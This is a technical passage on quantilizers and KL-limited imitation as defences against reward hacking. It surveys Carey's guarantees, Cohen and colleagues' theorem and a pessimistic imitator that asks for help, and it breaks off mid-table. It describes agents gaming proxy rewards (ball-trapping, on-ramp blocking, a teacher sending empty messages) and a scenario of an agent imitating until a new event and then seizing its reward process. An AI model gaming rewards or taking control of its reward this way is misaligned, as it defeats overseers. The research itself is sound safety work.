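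In this scheme, the AI learns what the user tends to do, and the user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed and how soon they might fail. The AI then quantilizes over the user's policy for a short period, scoring each option by the chance of success the user will report at the end of that period. The main danger is that an action corrupts the report, for example by manipulating the user into false optimism. If the user would take such an action with probability ε during the period, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most ε/q.

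The user's reports also give an upper bound on ε. Corruption counts as failure, so if a user is 99.9% sure of not failing in the next hour, ε is at most 0.1%. With q = 0.1, the risk for that hour is at most 1%. The periods have to be short because users mostly want help with hard tasks, where they expect to fail eventually but not immediately. After each period, the user reports again and the AI can repeat the process. Twenty such periods would carry a total risk of at most 20%, as long as ε is no higher at the start of any of them.

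This limit is only as good as the user's judgement. A human chess player would misjudge many of a strong program's best moves, and a user may misjudge an AI's actions outside chess too. Kosoy accepts that an AI restricted this way would play worse than one that simply tried to win.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions. It assumes an unknown penalty in the reward, rather than an arbitrary penalty on the whole sequence, so the agent can choose each action from the current state alone.

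### Carey's framework

Carey divides the true performance of an action into two parts, a stated reward U and an unstated part I:

true performance(a) = U(a) + I(a)

The stated reward is the proxy score. The unstated part is everything else the designer cares about, and the agent never observes it. If D(a) is the probability of an action in the demonstrations, the demonstrations are k-adequate when

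Σ D(a) · I(a) ≥ −k

A teacher therefore has to respect a requirement in the demonstrations, even if the instructions leave it out. The assumption in *When to use quantilization* is that teachers may forget to penalize some failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves.

Suppose that the unstated part is never positive, so an action can be worse than its score but never better. Then −I is the amount by which the score overestimates true performance. It averages at most k in the demonstrations, so the earlier bound on overestimates gives the guarantee

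average true performance ≥ average stated reward − k/q

For example, suppose a company's administrators deal with full disks as follows, and the stated reward gives points for the space they free.

| Action | Share of demonstrations | Stated reward | Unstated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner what to delete | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Delete temporary files | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| Compress old logs | 9.9% | 30 | 0 |
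| Delete the backups | 0.1% | 40 | −200 |

The unstated part averages −0.2, so k is 0.2.

| Selected fraction q | Average stated reward | k/q | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 7.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 13.6 |
| 0.1 | 30.1 | 2 | 28.1 |
| 0.01 | 31.0 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 0.001 | 40.0 | 200 | −160.0 |

Selecting the best tenth works well because compressing logs is fairly common among administrators and much better than what they usually do. Going from the best tenth to the best hundredth adds less than one point of stated reward but lowers the guarantee by another 18 points. *When to use quantilization* makes the general point that, without a group of actions that are both common and clearly better than average, the company should simply imitate the administrators.

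Reviewers can estimate k by scoring how well each recorded clean-up really went and subtracting its stated reward from that score. But if no recording included a deleted backup, the company would estimate k as zero and claim a guarantee of 30 points at q = 0.01, when the correct figure is 11.

### When the unstated part can be positive

The guarantee fails if the unstated part has no upper limit, because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can then offset hidden losses. Suppose asking the owner has an unstated benefit of 20 points, perhaps because owners often notice other problems with the server. This adds 10 points to the average, so the demonstrations are still 0.2-adequate if deleting the backups loses 10,200 points instead of 200. Imitation still achieves 6.8. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never asks the owner, so it loses the benefit, and it deletes the backups 1% of the time. Its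 average true performance is −71.9, although the formula without hidden benefits would give a guarantee of 28.1.

Carey's theorem also covers this case if the unstated part never exceeds some number c. The shortfall c − I is then never negative and averages at most k + c in the demonstrations, so it averages at most (k + c)/q after selection. Rearranging gives

average true performance ≥ average stated reward − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

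With c = 20 and q = 0.1, the last term, which grows without limit as c increases, is 180 points and the guarantee is −151.9. Carey proves that if the unstated part is unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action less often than the demonstrators and another more often, and the first action could have a large hidden benefit and the second a large hidden loss.

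Quantilizers also lose their advantage if the unstated part can't fall below some limit but can be arbitrarily high. The best guarantee then comes either from imitation or from always taking the top-scoring action. In the first version of the example, if the company knew only that the unstated part never falls below −200, imitation would give the best guarantee, 6.8. If the limit were −10, always taking the top-scoring action would guarantee 30.

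Carey shows that choosing the single action with the best weighted sum of stated reward and similarity to the demonstrations can lead to unlimited losses when actions vary continuously, although this compromise appears safer. With continuous actions, each exact action has zero probability under the demonstrations, so they provide no information about the part of its reward that was left unstated.

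Whether the unstated part has an upper limit depends on the task. *When to use quantilization* predicts that a fully autonomous system doing general work could cause enormous benefits or harms that the stated reward omits, which leaves imitation as the only option. Quantilization is more plausible for a limited task where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, the stated reward and the demonstrations together cover everything important, and selection doesn't remove large benefits that nobody noticed.

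### Carey's experiments with three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games whose stated rewards are easy to exploit. In each game, Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the stated reward.

| Game | Demonstrations | Stated reward | True goal | How the reward-trained agent exploited it |
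|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey played all the Mountain Car games. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper runs in about four hours. Their separate counts, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735, not 3,835. The pinball games came from an existing dataset of people playing Atari games.

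The quantilizers had better true performance than the reward-trained agent in all three games, but they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than the imitator. The Hopper result makes sense because forward lean correlates with good performance in the human runs, so the best-scoring runs also had better true performance.

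Video Pinball is the only one of the three games with a theoretical guarantee, because trapping the ball can only reduce true performance. But that guarantee is a lower limit, which can be below the performance of imitation, so the result doesn't contradict it. Carey notes that the guarantee could also be weaker in practice because the quantilizers had only a sample of human play and the trained network only approximates the selected distribution. Sampling error was probably serious at strong selection, since the best 1% is about 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

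These experiments are early evidence from small networks and simple games. They support the claim that staying near human behaviour limits exploitation of a bad score, but only weakly support the claim that selecting among human actions improves on copying them.

### Later tests and a different assumption

Limiting how far a policy moves from a trusted reference has since become a standard defence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it central, but warns that reducing optimization pressure doesn't make an unreliable reward reliable.

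*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later tested a human-like reference in a simulation of a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. The reference policy is based on a common model of human driving, not on recordings of actual drivers. The proxy score is average speed, and the true reward is negative total commute time. Cars trained only on speed kept highway traffic flowing freely by blocking the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

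| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Human-driving model | −2.28 |
| Trained on speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on speed, penalty for leaving the reference | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The penalized policy had half the reference's loss and came close to the policy trained on the true reward. However, this result uses the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have trouble finding.

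The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* doesn't require errors to go in only one direction. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference, and the penalty depends on the average density ratio, computed over the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. Similar reasoning gives a quantilizer a guarantee in Carey's setting. If the unstated part has standard deviation σ in the demonstrations, then

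average true performance ≥ average stated reward − k − σ · √(1/q − 1)

In the first version of the administrators' example, σ is 6.3 and the guarantee at q = 0.1 is 10.9. This is lower than the 28.1 from Carey's formula, but it also holds if some actions have hidden benefits. In the second version, σ is about 323 and the guarantee is about −939. The rare deletion of backups accounts for nearly all of σ, so a company whose recordings happen to omit it would again overstate the guarantee.

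*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy against the worst true reward compatible with the assumed correlation. Its methods did better in the worst case than the earlier penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the correlation places no limit on the true reward of actions that the reference never takes, so the guarantee covers only policies that avoid those actions.

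### How far human behaviour can serve as a standard

Trusted people occasionally do serious harm. If one administrator in 10,000 would delete the backups, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could delete them up to 10% of the time. The company can have reviewers remove harmful actions from the recordings. This makes the reference much safer and adds very little hidden selection, because removing one action in 10,000 makes every other action only 0.01% more likely. However, reviewers can remove only the actions they recognize as harmful.

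Like any small test, recordings may miss the rarest mistakes. This matters less if the system only repeats recorded actions, because it can't select any others and reviewers can inspect them all. But when a situation differs from the recordings, a person has to choose a new action or a model has to generalize. Recordings can also mislead if teams delete failed runs or stop recording after an accident.

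The choice of demonstrators can also hide selection, as a quality filter on pretraining text does. Hiring only the top 5% of applicants on a test hides 3.0 nats, and this matters most when the test resembles the proxy score. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* discusses teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Such teachers may all exploit the tests as far as they can, in which case k would already be large and choosing among them would provide little protection. It is better to choose demonstrators for their safety record and to collect their demonstrations before anyone's pay depends on the score.

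Some human actions are safe only at human speed and scale. An administrator who clears ten disks a day and deletes the wrong backups on one disk in 10,000 will make that mistake about once in 1,000 working days. A system that acts exactly like this person but clears 100,000 disks a day will make it about ten times a day. Colleagues also have less time to notice a problem and step in. Limiting the system to a human pace would solve both problems but remove much of the reason for using it.

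Many copies of a system can also all take the same action at once when people would not. MIRI gives the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose each of 1,000 traders has a 1% chance of selling a certain share today. If 1,000 copies of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 all give selling the top score, every copy sells. Each copy is only 100 times as likely to sell as a trader, but 1,000 independent traders would almost never all sell on the same day. The company can avoid this by treating the behaviour of all the copies as one action and quantilizing over that. The reference distribution should then reflect that real traders sometimes panic together, which makes a joint sale more likely than if they acted independently.

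Finally, people almost never succeed at tasks beyond human ability, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to select a success. As with a pretrained model that rarely produces useful answers, the bound then helps only if harmful attempts are much rarer than successful ones. Kosoy's repeated short periods are one possible answer. In chess, an AI could keep finding positions that the user recognizes as good but would need luck to reach alone, and over a whole game the AI would play much better than the user. But this requires the user to judge each intermediate position, which may not be possible in a task that people understand poorly.

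*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checks individual training updates by forecasting their effects, without needing a safe reference policy. In its test settings, the method reached optimal performance, while methods like the one in *Correlated Proxies* often couldn't both avoid exploiting the reward and learn the best policy.

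## What an imperfect imitator does to the bound

When a situation differs from those in the recordings, the company needs an imitator, a model trained on the recordings to predict what its administrators would do. The quantilizer's bound is then a multiple of the imitator's probability of harm. That probability can be far higher than the administrators' own accident rate, because the imitator can give some probability to actions that no administrator would take.

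### Training and safety use opposite directions of KL divergence

Write d(a) for the demonstrator's probability of an action and m(a) for the imitator's. The usual way to train an imitator, called behavioural cloning, is to maximize the average log probability it gives to the recorded actions. As *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to minimizing

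KL(d || m) = Σ d(a) · log [ d(a) / m(a) ]

This average runs over the demonstrator's actions, so an action that the demonstrator never takes contributes nothing to the sum. If the imitator gives such an action some probability, this affects the average only by leaving less for the other actions. Safety depends on KL(p || d), where p is the optimized policy. This divergence averages over the optimized policy's actions, and it is infinite if the policy ever takes an action that the demonstrator never takes.

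Suppose the administrators never delete the backups, but the imitator gives this action a probability of 0.0001 and scales down everything else in proportion. KL(d || m) is then −log 0.9999, or about 0.0001 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 can raise the probability of deletion to 10%. The company might report that the administrators have never deleted the backups and wrongly conclude that the risk after selection is zero.

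The recordings contain very little evidence against such a mistake, because each one is only 0.01% more likely under a perfect imitator than under the flawed one. The company would need about 30,000 recordings of the same situation before the data became 20 times as likely under the perfect imitator. To rule out a probability of one in ten million, it would need about 30 million recordings. Testers would need the same number of clean samples, but a computer can generate those, whereas people have to produce the recordings.

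More generally, if KL(d || m) is ε, the imitator's total probability for actions that the demonstrator never takes is at most 1 − exp(−ε), or roughly ε. Selection can raise this to at most about ε/q. For example, an error of 0.01 nats allows a probability of 1% for such actions, which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise to nearly 100%. The company can't calculate ε from the training loss, because the loss includes the demonstrator's own unpredictability, and nobody knows how large that is.

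Training more heavily penalizes the opposite mistake, which is giving too little probability to an action the demonstrator does take. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability one in 10,000 and the imitator gives it one in 100 million, KL(d || m) is about 0.0008 nats, eight times as much as for the invented action. If the imitator gives it zero, the divergence is infinite. Training therefore favours imitators that spread some probability over actions the demonstrator could plausibly take, including some it never would.

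The company can't simply train in the other direction, because people can't state the exact probability of each thing they might do. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that an agent without access to the expert's policy can't calculate KL(imitator || expert), but can use demonstrations to evaluate KL(expert || imitator).

A demonstrator that is itself a model can report its probabilities. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that a student model with such a teacher can learn to keep KL(student || teacher) small. When the teacher reveals only the probability of each action taken, their guarantee assumes that no candidate student makes any sequence of actions more than a fixed number of times as likely as the teacher does. That assumption is itself a cap on the density ratio, which a safety argument would need to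 establish. Even then, a small KL divergence limits rare actions only loosely, as the two-outcome formula showed.

### Two small divergences do not add up to a third

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows with a two-outcome example that an optimized policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the demonstrator, without the policy being close to the demonstrator. Ordinary distances don't behave this way, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A is fairly close to C.

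Suppose the demonstrator never takes a bad action, while the imitator takes it with probability ε/2, for some positive ε no larger than 1. Suppose also that the optimized policy is identical to the imitator, so the KL divergence between them is zero. KL(demonstrator || imitator) is −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(optimized || demonstrator) is infinite, however small ε is. Setting ε = 0.0002 gives the numbers in the backup example before any selection.

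A person might do almost anything once in a billion times, so the administrators' true probability of deleting the backups may not be exactly zero. If it is one in a billion, all three divergences are finite, but the imitator is still 100,000 times as likely as the administrators to delete the backups. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 can raise that factor to 100 million.

### Near-optimal behaviour after a new event

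Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that even a very careful imitator can still make this kind of mistake. They study an idealized Bayesian imitator based on Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator and gives each a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. It then updates the weights according to how well each program predicted the recorded actions, and predicts new actions with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

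Suppose something happens for the first time, and a short program can describe this event. The theorem says that some policy then gets almost the highest possible reward from that point on, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays small. The proof gives a limit of Δ bits, with

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + c

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function and E is the new event. The third term concerns the product of v, the reward the policy has to exceed, and ξ, the probability that the predictive model gave to the history so far. The constant c covers the code for a planner. One bit is 0.69 nats. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying, so its limit is about twice as high as necessary.)

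For every program the imitator considers, the proof builds a second program that behaves the same way until E happens and then switches to the near-optimal policy. The switch takes at most Δ extra bits of code, so the new program's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the old one's. The two programs make identical predictions before E, so no demonstration up to that point can change their relative weight. So when E happens, programs that predict the near-optimal policy hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times its probability under that policy, which limits the KL divergence to Δ bits.

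This argument also applies to quantilizers, because it limits the density ratio. A cap of 1/q on whole sequences of actions can't exclude the near-optimal policy if 1/q is at least 2^Δ. Δ doesn't depend on the demonstrator's character. Even if the administrators would never respond to the new event in this way, the imitator has no recordings that show this.

The theorem is a safety problem only if near-optimal reward means bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the maximum reward forever by taking control of the process that assigns its rewards. They assume that only unsafe strategies like this one achieve near-maximal reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. Such an agent could copy the imitator until a new event occurs, using none of its KL budget, and then switch to an unsafe strategy.

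The numbers may still be large by current standards. A planner that fits into 100 bytes takes up 800 bits, or 555 nats, whereas the reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI described reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. But the limit applies to the agent's whole lifetime, and a budget of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats after 100,000 tokens.

### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

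More demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but they affect the theorem only through K(E). This term may rise because the simplest events may already have happened, so the next new one may take a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They suggest comparing the simplest new event in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month.

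The clock alone provides such events. After t steps, the next power of two arrives by step 2t, and a program can describe it by giving the exponent. The exponent is 20 after a million steps, which takes about five bits, and 40 after a trillion, which takes about six. A million times as much experience therefore raises this part of the limit by only about one bit, or 0.7 nats.

The construction needs only an event that the imitator can recognize and has never seen, so it still works if nothing important happens at step 2^40, as a large company might object. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

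Other ways to limit the distance from the reference can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the favoured action was before. A limit of 0.1 lets a policy move 10% of its probability to an action that the reference never takes. A finite limit on KL divergence would at least rule that out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

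### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model by training an agent with reinforcement learning to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's replies and was also the agent's reference. After each reply, a small sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student sounded. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

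The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each conversation because they had trouble tuning the usual per-token penalty. A weak penalty no longer constrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to constrain it kept it from learning anything. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

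The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The reply was usually empty too, and the sentiment model scored it as neutral, worth 0.5. Because empty turns are short, more of them fit into the conversation, and the agents collected more rewards. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and agents with that budget sent empty messages less reliably.

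Most of the KL divergence came in the first few messages. Once a transcript contains several empty messages, Mixtral predicts more of them, so sending more adds almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without raising the KL budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The divergence per token had halved, but the agents' behaviour was no closer to Mixtral's. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the divergence per token.

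Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the policy that had undergone less optimization.

| Comparison | Less optimized policy "better" | Less optimized policy "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and Mixtral | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and Mixtral | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A policy within 10 nats of its reference can always do something only if the reference does it at least once in 22,026 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They infer that the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced Mixtral's training text, although it is at most 10 nats from Mixtral.

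This inference is plausible but indirect, because they didn't measure how often such conversations occur in the training text. Web pages also contain blank templates and broken transcripts, so Mixtral may have learned some of this behaviour from its data. If so, part of the problem comes from the data rather than from inaccurate imitation.

Cohen and colleagues note that Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and they consider today's systems too weak to show directly the failure the theorem describes. The theorem says that near-optimal policies are easy to reach because a short program can describe them as optimal. Silence is simple for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't test that step. It does show an agent using a modest budget to push a predictive model into simple behaviour that would be rare in people. Cohen and colleagues call this result bad but not catastrophic.

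In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter thought that a KL penalty toward the "true base policy" would work as intended, but agreed that nobody can implement it. Such a penalty would rule out everything the demonstrator never does, but would only weakly discourage actions the demonstrator takes very rarely.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

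The imitator's own mistakes can also lead to situations that no recording covers. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) gives the example of a driver who always keeps the same speed and distance behind the car ahead. The imitator has a small probability of drifting out of this position, and inertia then carries it into an unsafe one, from which it has learned to recover.

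Now suppose engineers add a filter after training that blocks every unsafe position. When the car drifts, the filter allows only a move onto a side strip. The strip is safe, but neither the driver nor the imitator has been there before, so the imitator hasn't learned to rejoin the road and stays on the strip for the rest of the trip.

If the car drifts off its normal course with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns, it spends on average about 5% of a 100-step trip off course, and 37% of a 1,000-step trip. Geiger and Straehle prove that when engineers add the filter only after training, the error can grow with the square of the trip's length, until the whole trip is affected. If the filter is active during training, the error grows at most in proportion to the length, provided the imitator learns to visit nearly the same situations as the driver.

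If drifting scores well, selection makes it more common. A quantilizer that uses q = 0.1 at each step can raise the probability of drifting from 0.001 to 0.01 per step. The car then spends about 37% of a 100-step trip off course instead of 5%. An imitator whose errors look harmless in short tests can therefore be a poor reference for a long task.

Geiger and Straehle tested several imitators on about 1,500 recorded highway trajectories. Imitators without a filter crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of simulated trips. Imitators with a filter never did, even when the filter was added only after training. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the imitator, which may have caused some of the crashes. Training with the filter improved the match to human driving only slightly, so the worst case in the proof did not show up strongly in these short trips. But if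 a crash rate of 11% carried over to the real task, an unfiltered imitator would give no useful limit even at q = 0.1.

### Safe actions that the imitator misses

An imitator can also leave out actions that the demonstrator does take. In the simplest form of behavioural cloning, the imitator copies the recorded frequencies, so an action missing from the recordings gets a probability of zero. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, measure this with a coverage parameter γ. An imitator has coverage γ if

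m(a) ≥ γ · d(a) for every action in every situation

Searching the imitator's samples may then take up to 1/γ times as many draws to find a given action as searching the demonstrator's. If γ is zero, no amount of search is sure to find every action the demonstrator takes. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct tasks in which, with too few demonstrations, the imitator misses an essential action at least half the time. When it does, selecting among its actions can't match the demonstrator's performance.

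They also show that random noise is a poor remedy. To keep the imitator's average performance, the designer can add only a little noise, and each missing action then gets very little probability. Their method adds variety only where the recordings leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. For a small set of A possible actions, it starts from the estimate

(times recorded + 1) / (recordings of this situation + A)

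and mixes it with the recorded frequencies.

This remedy helps performance but can harm safety. Suppose, as before, the administrators compress old logs 9.9% of the time and delete the backups 0.1% of the time. There is a 35% chance that nobody compresses any logs in ten recordings. If the recordings contain neither action, the formula gives each a probability of 1/14, or 7.1%.

| Action | Administrators | Recorded frequencies | Estimate from the formula |
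|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 9.9% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Delete the backups | 0.1% | 0% | 7.1% |

The estimate is roughly right for the logs and 71 times too high for the backups. If the designer gives the estimate a weight of one quarter in the mixture, the imitator deletes the backups 1.8% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise this to 18%. The designer can't tell from the recordings alone whether a missing action is a good one that the administrators happened not to take or a bad one that they avoid.

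Wagenmaker and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots show how much the wider distribution helps selection. Across 16 household tasks, ordinary imitation succeeded 22.2% of the time and their method 23.5%. When they used a score learned from 2,000 trial runs to pick the best of several sampled actions at each step, success rose to 36.3% with ordinary imitation and 63.4% with their method. With selection based on 100 trial runs, a real robot arm put corn in a pot in 5 of 20 attempts using ordinary imitation and 13 of 20 using their method.

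The two imitators looked almost the same before selection but behaved very differently after it. These results are about success, not rare accidents, but they suggest that in safety tests, too, an imitator's average performance doesn't show which actions a later search can find.

### Tasks the model cannot do in the human way

Some imitation errors make the stated pressure too high instead of too low. Suppose a person and a model can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the model can't follow the person's method. An imitator trained to fill in the grid the way the person does will usually get the puzzle wrong, because it copies how the answers look without the reasoning behind them.

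Suppose the person solves 90% of the puzzles, and the imitator has an independent 80% chance of filling each of a puzzle's 50 empty cells correctly. The imitator then solves a whole puzzle about once in 70,000 attempts. A system that always finds the solution is 11.2 nats from the imitator but only 0.1 nats from the person.

The bound weakens because the quantilizer has to select so strongly. It needs q = 1/70,000 to return only correct solutions, and at that level it could raise the probability of a harmful action from one in a million to 7%. With the person as the reference, q = 0.9 would be enough. A KL penalty avoids the strict cap on each action, but gives the designer little assurance that the system reaches the solution in a human way.

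Demonstrators could narrow the gap by working in a way the model can copy, for example by writing down every deduction, but this isn't always possible.

### An imitator that asks for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator to underestimate the probability of every action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action. Cohen and colleagues later called this imitator pessimistic and proposed it as the reference for reinforcement learning.

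For example, suppose that two models of the administrators remain plausible, with weights of 99.9% and 0.1%.

| Action | Model A (99.9%) | Model B (0.1%) | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner what to delete | 50% | 40% | 49.99% | 40% |
| Delete temporary files | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Compress old logs | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Delete the backups | 0% | 10% | 0.01% | 0% |
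| Hand over to an administrator | – | – | – | 10% |

The ordinary Bayesian average assigns a probability of 0.0001 to deleting the backups, and selection at q = 0.001 can raise this to 10%. The pessimistic imitator never deletes them, because one plausible model of the administrators assigns zero probability to their doing so. Instead, it hands over control 10% of the time.

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, two lines are enough to restore the quantilizer's bound:

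m(a) = lowest probability under any plausible model ≤ d(a)

p(a) ≤ m(a)/q ≤ d(a)/q

The company can now use the administrators' accident rate. When the system hands over control, an administrator acts with the usual human risk, so the total probability of harm is at most (1/q + 1) times that rate. Cohen and colleagues give the same argument for KL divergence. Since m(a) never exceeds d(a), any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator.

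The imitator ranks models by weight to decide which count as plausible. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models and asks for help more often. If the true demonstrator's model starts with weight w, the probability that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit how often the imitator asks. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

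A · (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions. This sum is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often on average. But it may never stop completely. For example, if θ at step t is 1/√t, the cubes have a finite sum although the expected number of requests grows without limit.

The method was tested on an invented travel agency. An imitator had to learn how an agent picks restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent and used α = 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients needed a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those steps. In one case, the best-supported model gave a recommendation a probability of 22%, but the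 imitator used 11%, the lowest value from any plausible model.

The imitator did far better than the theory guarantees. For these settings, the theoretical limit on the sum of θ³ is about 10^50, but a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The theorem implies that requests eventually become rare, but it can't be used to estimate how much help the company would have to provide.

The method also needs the imitator's initial set of models to include the true demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings, because no computer model of a person is exactly right. If every plausible model wrongly assigns some probability to deleting the backups, the pessimistic imitator does too. The designer must also choose α well below w without knowing w. A long initial period of demonstrations can help by raising the true model's weight, if most of the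 other models make clearly different predictions.

Someone has to be available to answer the imitator's requests while it runs. The models disagree most in new situations, so those produce the most requests, possibly when there is no time to wait. If the models disagree about everything, the imitator allows no action. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to a human demonstrator limits what a very capable system could achieve. They hope for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

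The full method takes too much computation to run. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described a practical approximation as an open question and said that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained this way. They suggested that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might be a first step, but were reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

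Wagenmaker and colleagues already use an ensemble to estimate their robots' uncertainty about the demonstrator. They train several models on random resamples of the recordings and measure how much the predictions differ. They use the disagreement to widen the range of actions, whereas a pessimistic imitator would use it to hold back and ask for help. A designer could instead give each action the lowest probability that any model in the ensemble assigns to it. If ten models each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly allowing an action, all ten would allow it only once in ten billion cases. But models trained on overlapping recordings tend to make the same mistakes, especially in situations none of the recordings cover.

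## One search stated against all four references

To compare the four references, suppose that a company's planner draws n plans from one of them and carries out the plan that a learned world model scores highest. Let u be the probability that a plan drawn from the reference solves the task, and h the probability that it is a harmful plan of a kind that outscores every other kind. All the values of u and h below are invented. The certified safe policy is a very cautious program that seldom solves the task, and its h is proven to be at most one in 100 million.

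The company draws n = 1/u plans, which gives it a 63% to 65% chance of finding at least one useful plan. Under best-of-n selection, the probability of harm is at most nh, which here equals h/u.

| Reference | u | h | n | KL, at most | Harm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 10% |
| SFT model | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 10 | 1.40 nats | 0.01% |
| Imitator | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 100 | 3.62 nats | 0.1% |
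| Certified safe policy | 0.000001 | at most 0.00000001 | 1 million | 12.82 nats | 1% |

A search from the certified policy has more than twice the KL of a search from the pretrained model, but its limit on harm is a tenth as high, so the KL figures don't rank the references by risk. The KL formula uses only n, whereas the limit on harm also depends on h.

Comparing h alone is misleading too. The certified policy's h is at most a thousandth of the SFT model's, yet its limit on harm is 100 times as high, because the planner needs 100,000 times as many draws. To match the SFT model, the certified policy would have to produce useful plans 100 times as often, or its designers would have to prove that h is at most one in ten billion. The ratio h/u, the number of harmful plans per useful plan, combines both effects. A 95% chance of finding a useful plan requires about three times as many draws,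 whichever reference is used, so all four limits roughly triple and their order stays the same.

If the planner always picks a harmful plan when it draws one, then with the pretrained model it carries out a useful plan 57% of the time and a harmful one 9.5% of the time. Tripling the draws raises these figures to 70% and 26%.

The administrators in this example never produce a harmful plan themselves, so the imitator's h comes entirely from copying errors.

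### One planner, four KL figures

The table describes four different planners. Here we measure the distance from each reference to just one of them, the planner that draws ten plans from the SFT model. It returns a useful plan about 65% of the time. If the two outcomes are "useful" and "not useful", the two-outcome formula gives this planner's minimum distance from any reference whose u is known.

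| Reference | KL of the same planner |
|---|---|
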